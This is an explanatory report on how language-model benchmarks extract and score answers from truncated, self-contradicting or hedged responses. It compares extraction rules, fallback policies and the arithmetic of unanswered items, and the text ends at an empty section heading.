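# How benchmarks grade reasoning that is cut off, contradicts itself or hedges

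## From a model's response to a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. Researchers ask a language model the questions, mark its responses and publish the percentage it got right, which readers use to compare models. Each question and its stored correct answer, the *reference answer*, form an *item*. The *Tutorial* for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing framework, describes an evaluation as a dataset of such items, a "solver" that produces an answer to each, and a "scorer" that grades the answers.

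A model's response is running text, though, sometimes many pages long, and software cannot compare it directly with the number 18. A program or a second language model first has to decide what the answer was. This is routine for most responses, but it gets difficult when the model reaches its length limit before giving an answer, when its working supports one answer and its last line gives another, or when it offers two answers without choosing between them. What should count as the model's answer in those cases, and how much does the choice change the score?

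### One item, step by step

GSM8K is a benchmark of grade-school arithmetic problems, with 1,319 items in its test set. In one of them, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for two dollars each, and the model has to work out how much she earns a day. EvalScope, another evaluation framework, stores the reference answer as "18", along with the working, 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 eggs and 9 × 2 = 18 dollars.

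The process starts with the prompt, where software adds instructions to the question. These instructions differ between frameworks even for the same question. In Inspect Evals' *GSM8K*, they are to show step-by-step working and end with a line containing "ANSWER:" followed by the answer. In EvalScope, they are to put the answer inside a LaTeX typesetting command that draws a box around it.

The model then generates its response one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A reasoning model first writes a *reasoning trace*, the text it produces while working towards an answer, and then writes its reply. Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) explain in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* that training rewards such models for a correct final response and for keeping to a set format. In the open Qwen3 models, this format puts the trace between a pair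 of tags so that software can separate it from the reply.

Anthropic's *Handling stop reasons* lists the usual reasons a model stops generating: it comes to a natural end, it produces a string the user chose in advance as a stop signal, or it reaches the *token limit*, the most tokens it may generate for one response. Anthropic's interface returns the reason along with the text. A response that stopped at the token limit is a *truncated response*, and the share of such responses in a run is the *truncation rate*.

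Suppose the model finishes its response to the ducks problem with the line `ANSWER: $18.00`. Its *declared answer* is `$18.00`, the answer it gives as its conclusion, even if the working supports a different one. An *extraction rule* then picks out the answer to be scored. Here, a short text pattern can find "ANSWER:" and take the rest of the line. It returns `$18.00`, which is not the same string as `18`.

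Normalisation converts different forms of the same answer into one form before they are compared. The numeric option in UK AISI's *Scorers* strips currency symbols, thousands separators and formatting marks, then compares the response and the reference answer as numbers, so 18.00 matches 18. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, gives 18, `$18`, 18.0 and a sentence ending in 18 as forms of one correct answer; a rule that covers only some of these forms will mark the others wrong. After normalisation, the grader compares the response with the reference answer and marks it "correct" or "incorrect". The working normally earns no credit either way. Where answers vary too much for a pattern to match, a language model called a *judge model* decides whether the response matches the reference answer.

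Finally, the software divides the number of correct answers by the number of items. On GSM8K, one item changes the score by about 0.076 of a percentage point. What this report calls the *denominator rule* determines whether items without an extracted answer count in the total. Inspect's pattern-matching scorers include these items and score them zero, and they log separately whether the response was empty or lacked the pattern.

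Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, write the whole sequence as one nested function. For a model *m*, the score is

*S*(*m*) = *A*(*E*(*I*(*m*, *P*(*D*))))

where *D* is the dataset, *P* the prompt, *I* the inference procedure (generation and stopping), *E* extraction and scoring, and *A* the averaging. The number at the end depends on every letter in the expression, and in the cybersecurity benchmarks they audited a single choice could move a model's score by more than 80 percentage points. The nesting also has a practical use. *E* operates on text that *I* has already produced, so an evaluator can store the responses, put a different *E* in place and score them again. This is *re-scoring*. Any difference it turns up comes from the scoring, since the model has not written a new word.

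### Why reasoning models make extraction harder

Multiple-choice benchmarks used to work without answer extraction. Software gave the model the question and the options, followed by a prefix such as "Answer:", and took as the answer whichever option letter the model rated most probable as the next token. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) calls this the conventional approach. Its advantage is that no response can run too long and every item yields exactly one letter.

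Scoring by letter probabilities requires the model to answer at once. A reasoning model does best after writing out a trace, so its letter comes hundreds or thousands of tokens later, if it gives a letter at all. Verma tested both scoring methods on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a four-option exam-style benchmark. A Qwen3-14B model scored 77.2% when software extracted the letter from its written response. The same weights scored 21.1%, a little below blind guessing, when software read the letter probabilities at the first position after a chat-formatted prompt, where the model was not reliably about to write a letter. The gap was 12.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and only 1.6 for Mistral-7B, so adding a constant can't correct for it. The gap can also change sign. On one cybersecurity benchmark, Berriche and colleagues got 86.6% from Gemma-4 by letter probabilities and 45.7% by extraction from its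 text.

Written responses pose a different problem because a trace contains many possible answers. Even the tidy solution to the ducks problem contains 16, 3, 4, 9, 2 and 18, and a careless extraction pattern could pick any of them. A model may also reach 26 dollars, then restart because it left out the muffins. Jo and colleagues describe models that answer an ambiguous question, continue reasoning and then revise the answer. They also found that the same model may box its answer in one response and write out the option's text instead of its letter in another.

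Ballon and colleagues measured how much the favoured answer changes over the course of a trace. They cut each trace at every tenth of its length, forced it to close and read the option-letter probabilities at that point, which applies the older method inside a trace. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, their five open models scored between 30.8% and 42.3% with no trace and between 49.0% and 73.1% with the full one. But on 7–11% of the questions, a model favoured the right option with no trace and a wrong one at the end. These are forced answers, and a model left alone might not have written any of them down. Still, an answer taken from the middle of a trace can be worse than the final one or, less often, better.

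The reasoning trace usually shares one token limit with the reply. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* states that thinking tokens count toward the limit for the whole turn, which is a hard ceiling. OpenAI tells developers that its models may spend from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens on reasoning and can reach the limit before producing any visible text. It recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when starting out. OpenAI also withholds the raw trace, so when one of its models hits the limit while still reasoning, the evaluator may get an empty string. An open model that fails in the same way leaves a long text in which an extraction rule might find a number that happens to match the correct answer.

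### Truncated, contradictory and hedged responses

Three invented responses to the ducks problem show where the difficulty lies. The first is truncated:

> Janet eats 3 of the 16 eggs, and 13 × 2 = 26.  
> But she also bakes with four of them, so the eggs left to sell

A *contradictory response* supports one answer in its reasoning and declares another, or declares several answers that cannot all be true:

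> 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 eggs, and 9 × 2 = 18 dollars.  
> ANSWER: 16

A *hedged response* qualifies its answer, or offers several candidates without choosing:

> She makes 18 dollars, or 26 if the muffin eggs are from the day before.  
> ANSWER: 18 or 26

A pattern that looks for "ANSWER:" finds no match in the truncated response. A rule that falls back on the last number in the text finds 26 and marks the item wrong. If the limit had fallen two lines later, just after the model worked out 18, the same rule would have marked it right. The contradictory response fails under the pattern because its answer line gives 16 instead of 18, although the arithmetic above it is correct. One reason to consider this fair is that the prompt asked for an answer line and the model got that line wrong. But GSM8K exists to test arithmetic, and a judge model that read the whole response might well give credit. The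 score for the hedged response depends on details that can seem too minor to report. A rule that takes the first number on the last line marks it right, a rule that takes the last number marks it wrong, and a rule that compares the whole line finds no match.

Some evidence suggests that contradictions cause parsers to fail. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) reports a manual check of responses that its parser could not handle, and attributes 47% of these failures to several contradictory answers and 31% to answers buried in thousands of tokens without a clear marker. However, the failures made up 1.3% of a sample of 500 responses, which is only six or seven responses. If the percentages refer to this sample, that is too few to support them.

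An *unparseable response* is one in which the extraction rule finds no answer. Unparseable and truncated responses are easy to confuse because they often overlap. In *ATLAS* (2025), a difficult science benchmark, the main extraction errors came from truncation and malformed output. But a response can finish and still lack the pattern the rule looks for. *QuickScope* (2026), which tests models on automatically generated puzzles, counts timeouts and unparseable responses separately. On its grid puzzles, GPT-5-mini timed out on fewer than one response in 10,000, while 9.3% of its responses were unparseable. The answers to those puzzles are areas or descriptions of paths, which can miss the expected format in more ways than a single number can.

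A scorer can also credit answers it finds in unfinished reasoning. Verma ran Qwen3-8B with its reasoning switched on and a limit of 256 tokens. Every response hit the limit and the average reply was zero tokens long, yet accuracy was 8.4%, so the scorer must have found the correct answers in unfinished traces. Verma's earlier book, *What Broke & Why* (2026), describes the opposite error: a Qwen3 model filled a 512-token limit with reasoning, and a fallback pattern then picked up an intermediate number, which made the model look broken. *PetriBench* (2026), a reasoning benchmark, has an explicit policy of crediting a truncated response only if it contains a parseable and correct answer.

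The share of truncated responses that yield an answer depends heavily on the extraction rule. Jo and colleagues gave five open models MMLU questions with a limit of 4,096 tokens, and between 2.8% and 6.8% of the responses ended with the reasoning unfinished, mostly because the model had begun to repeat itself. They scored each model's unfinished responses with whichever rule suited that model best. For three models, that rule required a phrase such as "X is the answer", and it found no answer in 31% to 55% of the unfinished responses. For the other two, the rule accepted a capital letter near the end of the text, and it found no answer in only 4% and 8%. Qwen3-8B, one of those two, got 42.1% of its unfinished responses right, well above the 25% that random letters would score. The other, a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, got 26.6%, so many of the letters extracted from its unfinished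 responses may not have been intended as answers.

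## The rules pipelines use to choose an answer

Evaluation code and the methods sections of papers contain a fairly small number of extraction rules. On a tidy response they all return the same answer, and on an untidy one they often don't. To compare them, take an invented question with options A to D and reference answer B. The model reaches its token limit just after writing this:

> The answer is B. Wait, option D also fits, so let me compare

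The model answered B and then began to express doubt about it. With a few hundred more tokens, it might have confirmed B or switched to D. The text doesn't show which it would have done, but the software still has to record a result.

Multiple-choice questions are supposed to be easy to grade because the answer is one of a few letters. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption by comparing extraction methods with human judgement. Most of the rules below have versions for letters and for numbers, and both have much the same problems.

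### What the rule gets to read

When grading a reasoning model's output, the software often removes the reasoning trace before it looks for an answer. It searches for the tag that closes the trace and discards everything up to that point.

Jo and colleagues describe the LM Evaluation Harness, an open framework from the research group EleutherAI, as the de facto community standard for reproducible evaluation. Since July 2025 it has had an option, `think_end_token`, that lets the user name the tag that closes a reasoning trace so that the harness can strip the trace. EleutherAI's *lm-eval 0.4.12* (2026), the May release, still lists the option, but the one-line description gives no rule for a trace that never closes because the model ran out of tokens.

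Other software handles that case in opposite ways. NVIDIA's *Reasoning Cleanup* describes a setting, on by default, that keeps the reasoning in the response when there is no closing tag. The parser in vllm-mlx's *vllm_mlx.reasoning.think_parser* treats everything after the opening tag as reasoning and leaves the answer field empty. If the worked response sits inside an unclosed trace, a pattern that looks for "answer is" finds B under NVIDIA's default but has no text to search after the vllm-mlx parser runs.

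When a model is cut off before it replies, an empty field is closer to what a user would have received. Keeping the unfinished trace may recover an answer the model had already worked out, but a rule designed for short replies could then pick any number or letter in the trace as the answer.

Switching on trace removal doesn't guarantee that the trace is removed, either. In July 2025, clefourrier (2025), a developer of the lighteval framework, tested a new removal option with a very small Qwen3 model on AIME25, a set of competition maths problems. The option worked, but it left many responses unchanged because they had no closing tag.

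NVIDIA's *Evaluation of Reasoning Models* warns that unfinished reasoning can leave an empty answer, which can cause errors in benchmarks that don't accept one. In *fix(api/task): handle None generation responses in process_results*, dankit (2026) reported that one unfinished response could crash a whole run in EvolvingLMMs-Lab's evaluation software, even if the other 99 of 100 responses had succeeded. The project merged a fix in May 2026.

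A trace can also contain two closing tags. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, studied a way of saving tokens in which software inserts the closing tag early to make the model answer. The model sometimes kept reasoning and then wrote its own closing tag. Cutting at the first tag leaves the extra reasoning in the text that the extraction rule searches, while cutting at the last tag removes it. The code in NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_eval.adapters.interceptors.reasoning_interceptor* deletes everything up to and including the last closing tag. Koh and colleagues' result covers forced endings, so it doesn't establish how often models close a trace twice without intervention.

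### Phrases, markers and boxes

The strictest rules accept an answer only after a set phrase or marker. LM Evaluation Harness' *Filters* gives this pattern for arithmetic problems:

`The answer is (\-?[0-9\.\,]+)`

The software searches for the exact words "The answer is" and a space, then captures an optional minus sign and an unbroken run of digits, full stops and commas. For the ducks problem, "The answer is 18" yields 18. "The answer is $18" yields nothing, because the dollar sign comes where the pattern requires a digit. "So the answer is 18" also yields nothing, because the pattern requires a capital T. "The answer is 18." yields "18.", which fails an exact comparison unless later cleaning removes the full stop. A second pattern in the same documentation avoids that error by requiring the last captured character to be a digit.

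The harness runs filters in sequence. The misleadingly named `take_first` filter keeps the first response when a model has answered the same question several times, not the first match within a response. A task can also define several sequences of filters for the same stored outputs, and each sequence gets its own row in the results.

Markers differ between frameworks even for one benchmark. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. Its original prompt has the model finish with "the answer is" and a letter, whereas EvalScope's *MMLU-Pro* specifies "ANSWER:" and the letter. XTuner, a training library, uses four hash signs followed by a number in its strict rule for GSM8K. The rule is for rewarding a model during training, but a benchmark could use the same code to score one.

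A strict marker rarely picks up something the model didn't mean as its answer, but it misses correct answers in a slightly different format. Some software tidies the response first to reduce these misses. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.evals.answer_parsing* removes bold marks and box commands before matching, recognises "Answer:" in many languages, and converts Arabic and Bengali option letters into Latin ones.

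Another marker is the `\boxed{}` command. One GSM8K configuration for Inspect Evals has the model end with "Therefore, the final answer is:" and the answer inside `\boxed{}`, and the extraction rule reads whatever is between the braces. People almost never write this command by accident, so a box is good evidence that the model is giving an answer. However, a model can also box an intermediate result, and if a response contains two boxes, the software has to choose between them.

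The worked response contains no "ANSWER:", no hash signs and no box. Rules that depend on those markers find nothing in it.

### First match or last match

When a pattern matches in several places, the software has to take one of them. MMLU-Pro's main pattern, as quoted by Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, a study of bias in multiple-choice tests, is:

`answer is \(?([A-J])\)?`

The question marks make the round brackets optional, so the pattern accepts both "answer is B" and "answer is (B)". A regular-expression search normally runs from left to right and stops at the first match, so it returns B in the worked response.

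Taking the first match fails when a response revises its answer. If a response contains "the answer is B" and, three paragraphs later, "the answer is D", the rule scores B. This pattern also doesn't check whether the letter stands alone. Some models write out the option's text instead of its letter, and "the answer is Helium" then returns option H.

The last match is preferable because models correct themselves. In a finished response, the last declared answer is usually the one the model reached after its checks. Nowak and colleagues take the last match at every step of their procedure.

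That argument assumes the response is finished. If it was cut off at the token limit, the last answer in the text may be one the model was still considering. The risk also depends on what counts as a match. In the worked response, the last match for "answer is" is still B, because D never follows that phrase. A looser rule that takes the last option letter anywhere in the text returns D, which the model mentioned only for comparison. The stricter rule is safer, but it would also have returned D if the response had been cut off after "Maybe the answer is D, but".

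Loose rules of this kind are common as a second or third resort. The version in MMLU-Pro is:

`\b[A-J]\b(?!.*\b[A-J]\b)`

Here `\b` marks the edge of a word, so the letter must stand alone, and the part in brackets requires that no other such letter comes later. With ten options, the range A to J includes the pronoun "I", so the pattern extracts option I from a response that ends "ANSWER: B. I hope this helps."

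For numbers, the equivalent is the last number in the text. XTuner's flexible option works this way but reads only the last 300 characters of the response because, according to a comment in the code, pattern matching on very long strings can be slow and the final answer is usually near the end. This is reasonable for a finished response, but in a truncated one the last number may be an intermediate result, like the 26 in the truncated ducks response. XTuner's strict rule also reads only the last 300 characters, so it misses a correctly marked answer if the model writes a long explanation after it.

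An evaluator could limit the damage by checking each response's stop reason. It could apply loose rules only to responses that ended naturally, and require an explicitly declared answer in truncated ones.

### Cascades

Most pipelines combine these rules into a cascade. The software tries a strict pattern first and moves to a looser one only if the strict one finds nothing. For MMLU-Pro the order is as follows:

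1. Look for "answer is" followed by a letter.
2. Look for "Answer:" or "answer:" followed by a letter.
3. Take the last lone capital letter from A to J.
4. Draw a random option.

Step 1 extracts B from the worked response, so the pipeline never reaches the lone-letter rule, which would have returned D. A response in EvalScope's format, "ANSWER: B", fails step 1. It also fails step 2, because that pattern allows a capital only in the first letter of "Answer". Step 3 extracts the B, provided that the model writes no lone capital after it.

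Nowak and colleagues adapted this cascade for a test in which the model writes out the chosen option in full instead of giving its letter. The first two steps look for the same phrases and take the text that follows. The third step searches the response for the wording of each option, and the fourth takes the last sentence. A small language model then compares the extracted text with each option and chooses the closest in meaning. This method assigns an answer to almost any response, including one whose last sentence only introduces more work.

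They also published how often each step supplied the answer on MMLU-Pro, which varied a lot by model. The "answer is" step supplied it for 98.6% of responses from Qwen3-14B and 99.6% from Gemma-3-12B, but only 72.8% from an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. For 17.1% of that model's responses, the pipeline fell back to the last sentence. Nowak and colleagues inspected these failures by hand and attributed them mainly to formatting, such as missing spaces.

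The same published procedure can therefore grade two models by different rules. Gemma's score is based almost entirely on answers it explicitly declared, while about a sixth of the DeepSeek model's answers are taken from the last sentence it wrote. Some of those sentences will contain the intended answer, but the evidence for them is weaker. A table of which steps produced the answers, like the one in *ABCD*, at least shows the difference.

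According to the README for TIGER-AI-Lab's official *MMLU-Pro* code, the choice of extraction method has only a minor impact on results. This is plausible for models that nearly always use the expected phrase, since every sensible rule would return the same letter. The choice could matter more for a model that misses the phrase a quarter of the time.

### A second model as the extractor

Instead of matching a pattern, the software can have another language model extract the answer from the response. FlagEvalMM, a framework for models that handle images as well as text, includes a prompt for extracting answers to mathematics problems. The prompt instructs the model to "Directly output the extracted answer with no explanation" and to give the letter if the answer is a choice. It then gives worked examples.

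A model extractor can extract answers in unusual formats, such as "I'd go with the second one", which none of the patterns above would catch. However, the code doesn't show how the extractor chooses an answer. For the worked response, it might return B as the only declared answer, D as the latest candidate, or nothing because the response is unfinished. Unless the prompt covers withdrawn and unfinished answers, the result depends on which model does the extracting.

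Pipelines can keep this cost down by using the model only as a backup. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) compared ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini accessed through an API with the same systems in their chat windows. They removed the formatting from the chat responses and put both sets through one procedure, so that differences in layout wouldn't affect the scores. For multiple-choice and numeric questions, the procedure tried a series of patterns first and used GPT-4o-mini to extract the answer if they failed. The procedure found an answer in 99.9% of responses.

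Wang and colleagues also checked 1,280 items by hand and agreed with the extractor on 98.7% of them. For most benchmarks, they took each model's lowest-scoring run on the benchmark and reviewed the items that the pipeline had marked incorrect or failed to extract. This is a good way to find correct answers that the pipeline missed, but it can't find many cases where the extractor gave credit for an answer that the model had rejected or never finished.

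### When the rule finds nothing

Every pipeline also needs a rule for responses with no extracted answer. There are four in common use.

*Turkish MMLU Pro* (Bayram, 2026), a Turkish benchmark with ten options per question, **counts an unparseable answer as wrong**. Its scorer drops everything up to the last closing tag, then unwraps the answer if the whole of it is in a box. It accepts a letter in one of several set forms, the exact text of an option, or a letter and text that agree. It treats anything else as unparseable. If a model gives no parseable answers, Bayram leaves it unranked instead of reporting a score of zero, because that result probably reflects a failure to follow the format. This happened to one of the 25 models in the pilot, a safety classifier.

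**Exclude the item.** The software divides the number of correct answers by the number of items that have an extracted answer. Excluding items makes sense when a comparison needs two answers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, tested whether ten models changed their judgements about legal contracts when a request contained more statements to judge, required more answers or required them in a different order. A missing label can't count as a changed label, so they compared only pairs in which both responses were valid. In one comparison this left 87 of the 90 planned pairs for Qwen-3.5-4B. For accuracy, they kept the invalid responses in the total and counted them as wrong, because excluding them would have rewarded a model for giving invalid responses to questions that were hard for it.

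**Some pipelines pick a random option** when they can't extract an answer. Nowak and colleagues describe this as standard in multiple-choice evaluation and use it as their own last resort, though they needed it only once on MMLU-Pro. Like scoring by letter probabilities, it gives every item an answer. It also gives an empty response a one-in-ten chance of credit on a ten-option question and a one-in-four chance on a four-option question. Unless the evaluator fixes the random seed, scoring the same stored outputs twice can give different results.

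**Ask again.** The official MMLU-Pro code has options to retry responses that reached the token limit and to rerun items that received no answer. These retries send the question again instead of showing the model its earlier response and requesting only the answer. Another option retries *wrong* answers, and TIGER-AI-Lab's sample command allows two such retries. The README describes this option as useful for testing. Scores obtained with it shouldn't be compared with ordinary single-attempt scores. Random guessing among ten options has an expected score of 10% with one attempt, but 27.1% (1 − 0.9³) with up to two retries of each wrong answer.

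An older scorer that Bayram kept for comparison had a similar flaw. If it couldn't match a response to an option, it chose one by text similarity. A response with a wrong letter could also reach this step, and the scorer might then choose the correct option instead. The flaw could only raise scores, because only wrong answers got this second chance. It added 2 to 13 percentage points in the pilot.

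### Published protocols for truncated responses

Zhang and colleagues count a response that runs out of tokens before giving its final labels as a failure of the configuration they tested. Their two Qwen models had 32,768 tokens for reasoning and labels combined. Each response in the main test covers 17 judgements about a contract and is valid only if it contains an allowed label for every one. One truncated response therefore loses 17 of the 2,091 judgements, or 0.8 of a percentage point, even if the model's reasoning had already reached most of them. Zhang and colleagues made no retries in the initial study. In the follow-up, they based the main scores on first attempts and reported retries after service failures separately.

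Bayram lets a truncated response score if the scorer can parse an answer from it, much as *PetriBench* does. Whether to accept or fail such responses depends on what the score is for. Someone choosing a model to review contracts needs complete output within a budget, so a half-written set of labels is a failure. Someone who wants to know whether a model can answer an exam question has more reason to accept a clear answer followed by an unfinished explanation.

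In Bayram's full results, the choice made almost no difference. Only one response was truncated across five runs of 12,000 questions each, because the prompt requested a single letter and the local models averaged about one token per answer. On long reasoning tasks, the same choice could affect hundreds of items.

### One response under every rule

The table applies the rules to the worked response, with B as the reference answer. Every row except the one on unclosed traces treats the text as part of the visible reply.

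| Rule | Extracted answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "ANSWER:" or hash-sign marker | None | Depends on the fallback |
| Contents of a box command | None | Depends on the fallback |
| First match for "answer is" | B | Correct |
| Last match for "answer is" | B | Correct |
| Last lone capital letter | D | Wrong |
| Last number | None | Depends on the fallback |
| MMLU-Pro cascade | B, at step 1 | Correct |
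| Bayram's strict scorer | Probably none, because of the text after B | Wrong |
| Model extractor | B, D or none | Depends on the prompt and model |
| Any pattern, after software discards an unclosed trace | None | Depends on the fallback |
| Fallback: count as wrong | None | Wrong |
| Fallback: exclude the item | None | Not counted |
| Fallback: draw a random option | A, B, C or D | Correct one time in four |
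| Fallback: ask again | Whatever the new response contains | Depends on the new response |

The result also depends on where the token limit falls. If the response had been cut off right after "The answer is B.", the last lone capital letter would have been B, and a model extractor would probably have returned B too. With nine more words, the lone-letter rule marked the response wrong. If the model had finished its comparison and chosen D, the first-match rule would still have returned B and marked the response correct, even though the final answer was wrong.

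## The arithmetic of unanswered items

Some fallback rules add correct answers, some reduce the number of items counted, and some do neither. Four quantities are enough to calculate how far each rule moves a score: the number of items *N*, the number of correct answers *C*, the number of items with no extracted answer *U*, and the number of options per question *k*. The other *W* = *N* − *C* − *U* items have a wrong answer.

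| Treatment of unanswered items | Score |
|---|---|
| Count as wrong | *C* / *N* |
| Exclude | *C* / (*N* − *U*) |
| Draw a random option | (*C* + *U*/*k*) / *N*, on average |
| Recover a correct answer for a share *r* | (*C* + *rU*) / *N* |

The last row covers any further step that recovers more answers, such as searching the text with a looser pattern or asking the model again. Only correct answers recovered this way count towards *r*.

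All four scores have the form (*C* + *rU*) / *N*. Counting unanswered items as wrong sets *r* to 0, and random drawing sets it to 1/*k* on average. Exclusion sets it to *C* / (*N* − *U*), the model's accuracy on the items it did answer:

(*C* + *U* × *C*/(*N* − *U*)) / *N* = *C* / (*N* − *U*)

Dropping the unanswered items therefore gives the same score as assuming that the model would have got them right as often as the ones it answered.

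Without any assumption, *r* could be anything from 0 to 1, so the score lies between *C*/*N* and (*C* + *U*)/*N*. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, derives the same bounds for any sample with missing outcomes. The distance between the bounds is the share of outcomes that are missing, here *U*/*N*. Excluding unanswered items assumes that whether an outcome is missing has nothing to do with what it would have been, which statisticians call "missing at random". Manski thinks this assumption is rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment. The bounds also assume that answers were extracted correctly, so they don't account for an extraction rule that picked the wrong letter out of a finished response.

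Readers can convert a score that counts unanswered items as wrong into one that excludes them by dividing it by the share of items answered. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) does this for a small Gemma-3 model on GPQA Diamond. The model scored 35.9% over all samples and gave a usable option in 92.9% of them, so its score excluding the rest is 38.6%. In the unusable responses, the model typically gave a value it had computed instead of an option letter.

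### When two models change places

Take 500 four-option questions. Model A gets 340 right and leaves 100 unanswered, while model B gets 360 right and leaves 20 unanswered.

| Treatment | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | 340/500 = 68.0% | 360/500 = 72.0% |
| Draw a random option, on average | 365/500 = 73.0% | 365/500 = 73.0% |
| Exclude | 340/400 = 85.0% | 360/480 = 75.0% |
| Assume every unanswered item is correct | 440/500 = 88.0% | 380/500 = 76.0% |

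On the same responses, B leads by four points or trails by ten, depending on the grading rule. Under random drawing, the models tie only on average. In a single run, one model would come out ahead by chance more than nine times in ten, usually by less than a percentage point.

If the same *r* applies to both models, A overtakes B once *r* exceeds

*r*\* = (*C*<sub>B</sub> − *C*<sub>A</sub>) / (*U*<sub>A</sub> − *U*<sub>B</sub>) = 20/80 = 0.25

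This happens to be the chance of guessing right among four options, which is why the scores tie. With ten options, drawing answers at random would leave B ahead by 72.4% to 70.0%.

A crossover occurs only if *r*\* lies between 0 and 1, which requires one model to have both fewer right answers and fewer wrong answers than the other. A has 340 right and 60 wrong, and B has 360 right and 120 wrong, so their order depends on how unanswered items are treated. If B had only 50 wrong answers, it would lead at every common value of *r*.

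Exclusion differs slightly because it gives each model its own *r*, here 0.85 for A and 0.75 for B. It ranks models by the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, about 5.7 for A and 3 for B. Exclusion reverses the order only if A has fewer right answers than B and, by a larger percentage, fewer wrong ones.

Recovery rates can also differ between models, since a looser pattern may suit one model's style and not another's. If none of B's 20 unanswered items is correct, A needs more than 20 of its 100 to be correct to take the lead, and if all of B's are correct, A needs more than 40. The order stays the same however unanswered items are treated only when one model's lower bound is above the other's upper bound.

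How unanswered items are treated matters much less when there are few of them. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell when to act on a request and when to ask a question first. GPT-OSS-120B got 7,211 of 8,640 tasks right, and 185 responses still hit the token limit after retries with larger limits. Its score is 83.5% if those responses count as wrong, 85.3% if they are excluded and 85.6% if they all count as right.

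The same missing responses distort a score more when it requires several answers to be right together. Li and colleagues also scored groups of six related tasks, in which a model succeeds only if it gets all six right. GPT-OSS-120B succeeded on 502 of 1,440 groups, or 34.9%. Excluding the 144 groups with a truncated response raises this to 38.7%, which is above the 36.5% upper bound the model would have reached if every missing answer had been right. The model had already made a visible mistake in 120 of the excluded groups, so exclusion removed groups that were certain to fail. Exclusion can't push a score above the upper bound when items are scored singly.

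### Finished and truncated items

Some truncated responses still yield an answer, so Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, split accuracy according to whether the response finished:

accuracy = *F* × *p* + (1 − *F*) × *q*

*F* is the share of responses that finished, *p* is the accuracy on those, and *q* is the accuracy on the truncated ones. They ran Qwen3-8B on the full GSM8K test set with its reasoning switched on and a limit of 512 tokens. It finished 37.4% of its responses and got 99.0% of those right, against 31.8% of the rest:

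0.374 × 99.0% + 0.626 × 31.8% = 37.0% + 19.9% = 56.9%

This matches the observed score because the equation holds for any run split into two groups. Nie and colleagues call it an accounting identity. It is useful because it shows where the points came from. The score would be 37.0% if every truncated response were counted as wrong and 99.0% if they were all excluded. The same model with reasoning switched off scored 93.1% at this limit, so excluding truncated responses would also reverse which mode scores higher.

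The 19.9 points from truncated responses depend on the extraction rule. The software looked for a box, then four hash signs, then "Final answer:", and if it found none of these, it took the last number in the text. Nie and colleagues report that accuracy falls below 6% without this kind of recovery, which they attribute to truncated responses rarely containing an answer that software can parse. That can't be the whole explanation, because finished responses alone contributed 37.0 points. They also report that only 6.1% of responses had an explicit final-answer marker and that 93.8% of those were correct, so correct responses with a marker made up 5.7% of all items. Most of the finished responses must have needed the last-number rule too, so *p* depends on extraction, as *q* does.

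The split between finished and truncated responses also depends on how "finished" is defined. Nie and colleagues counted a response as finished only if it stopped before 95% of the limit. If stopping anywhere before the limit counts, 41.3% finished, so about 4% of the responses ended on their own but were classed as truncated.

Rearranging the equation shows that the gap between the excluded score and the full one is the truncation rate times the difference between *p* and *q*. Here that is 0.626 × 67.2, or 42 points. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) uses this product to audit its own results, and flags any combination of model and category where the product reaches four points. It presents the product as a worst-case limit on the effect of truncation, but the effect can be larger, up to the truncation rate itself. If truncated and finished responses pass equally often,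 the product is zero, even if the grader has misjudged every truncated one.

### Why exclusion favours models that run out of tokens

Harder questions tend to need longer reasoning, so models reach the token limit on them more often. Suppose a benchmark has 250 easy items and 250 hard ones. A model gets 90% of the easy items and 50% of the hard ones right when it finishes, but it runs out of tokens on 4% of the easy items and 36% of the hard ones. It finishes 400 items and gets 296 of them right. Excluding the unfinished items gives a score of 74.0%, and counting them as wrong gives 59.2%. With enough tokens to finish everything at the same success rates, the model would score 70.0%. Excluding unfinished items comes closer to that figure in this example, but it overestimates the score, and the error grows as the model leaves more of the hard items unfinished.

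Excluding items without valid responses raises accuracy even if those items are of average difficulty, because they had been scored as wrong. *IsoSci* (2026), a benchmark of paired science problems, reports that Qwen3-32B's accuracy rises from 37% to 54% when it counts only items with valid responses in both of the settings it compares, and takes this as confirmation that invalid responses concentrate on harder items. But the restriction kept 67.4% of the items, and 37 divided by 0.674 is 54.9, so removing items already scored as wrong would be enough to produce the whole rise.

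Other models' scores on the same kinds of item are better evidence. In the tests by Li and colleagues, 171 of GPT-OSS-120B's 185 truncated responses came from two of the four task types, object allocation and stable matching. Those types were also the hardest for Claude-5-Sonnet and Gemini-3.1-Pro, whose responses all parsed. Claude was right on about 80% of the items in those two types and about 95% in the other two. But length and difficulty aren't the same. Truncation was far more common on the largest tasks than on the smallest, yet in the half of the tasks used for the main comparison, GPT-OSS-120B's finished responses were right about equally often on both (85% and 84%).

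Human exams have a similar problem. *An IRT-based Model for Omitted and Not-reached Items* (Guo and Xu, 2019) treats a test-taker's tendency to leave blanks as related to ability. In simulations, this estimated the test's properties more accurately than deleting incomplete records did. In a timed exam, the questions a student never reaches are usually the last ones. A benchmark normally applies its limit to each item separately, so the questions it cuts off tend to be those that need a lot of reasoning.

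### Truncation that differs between conditions

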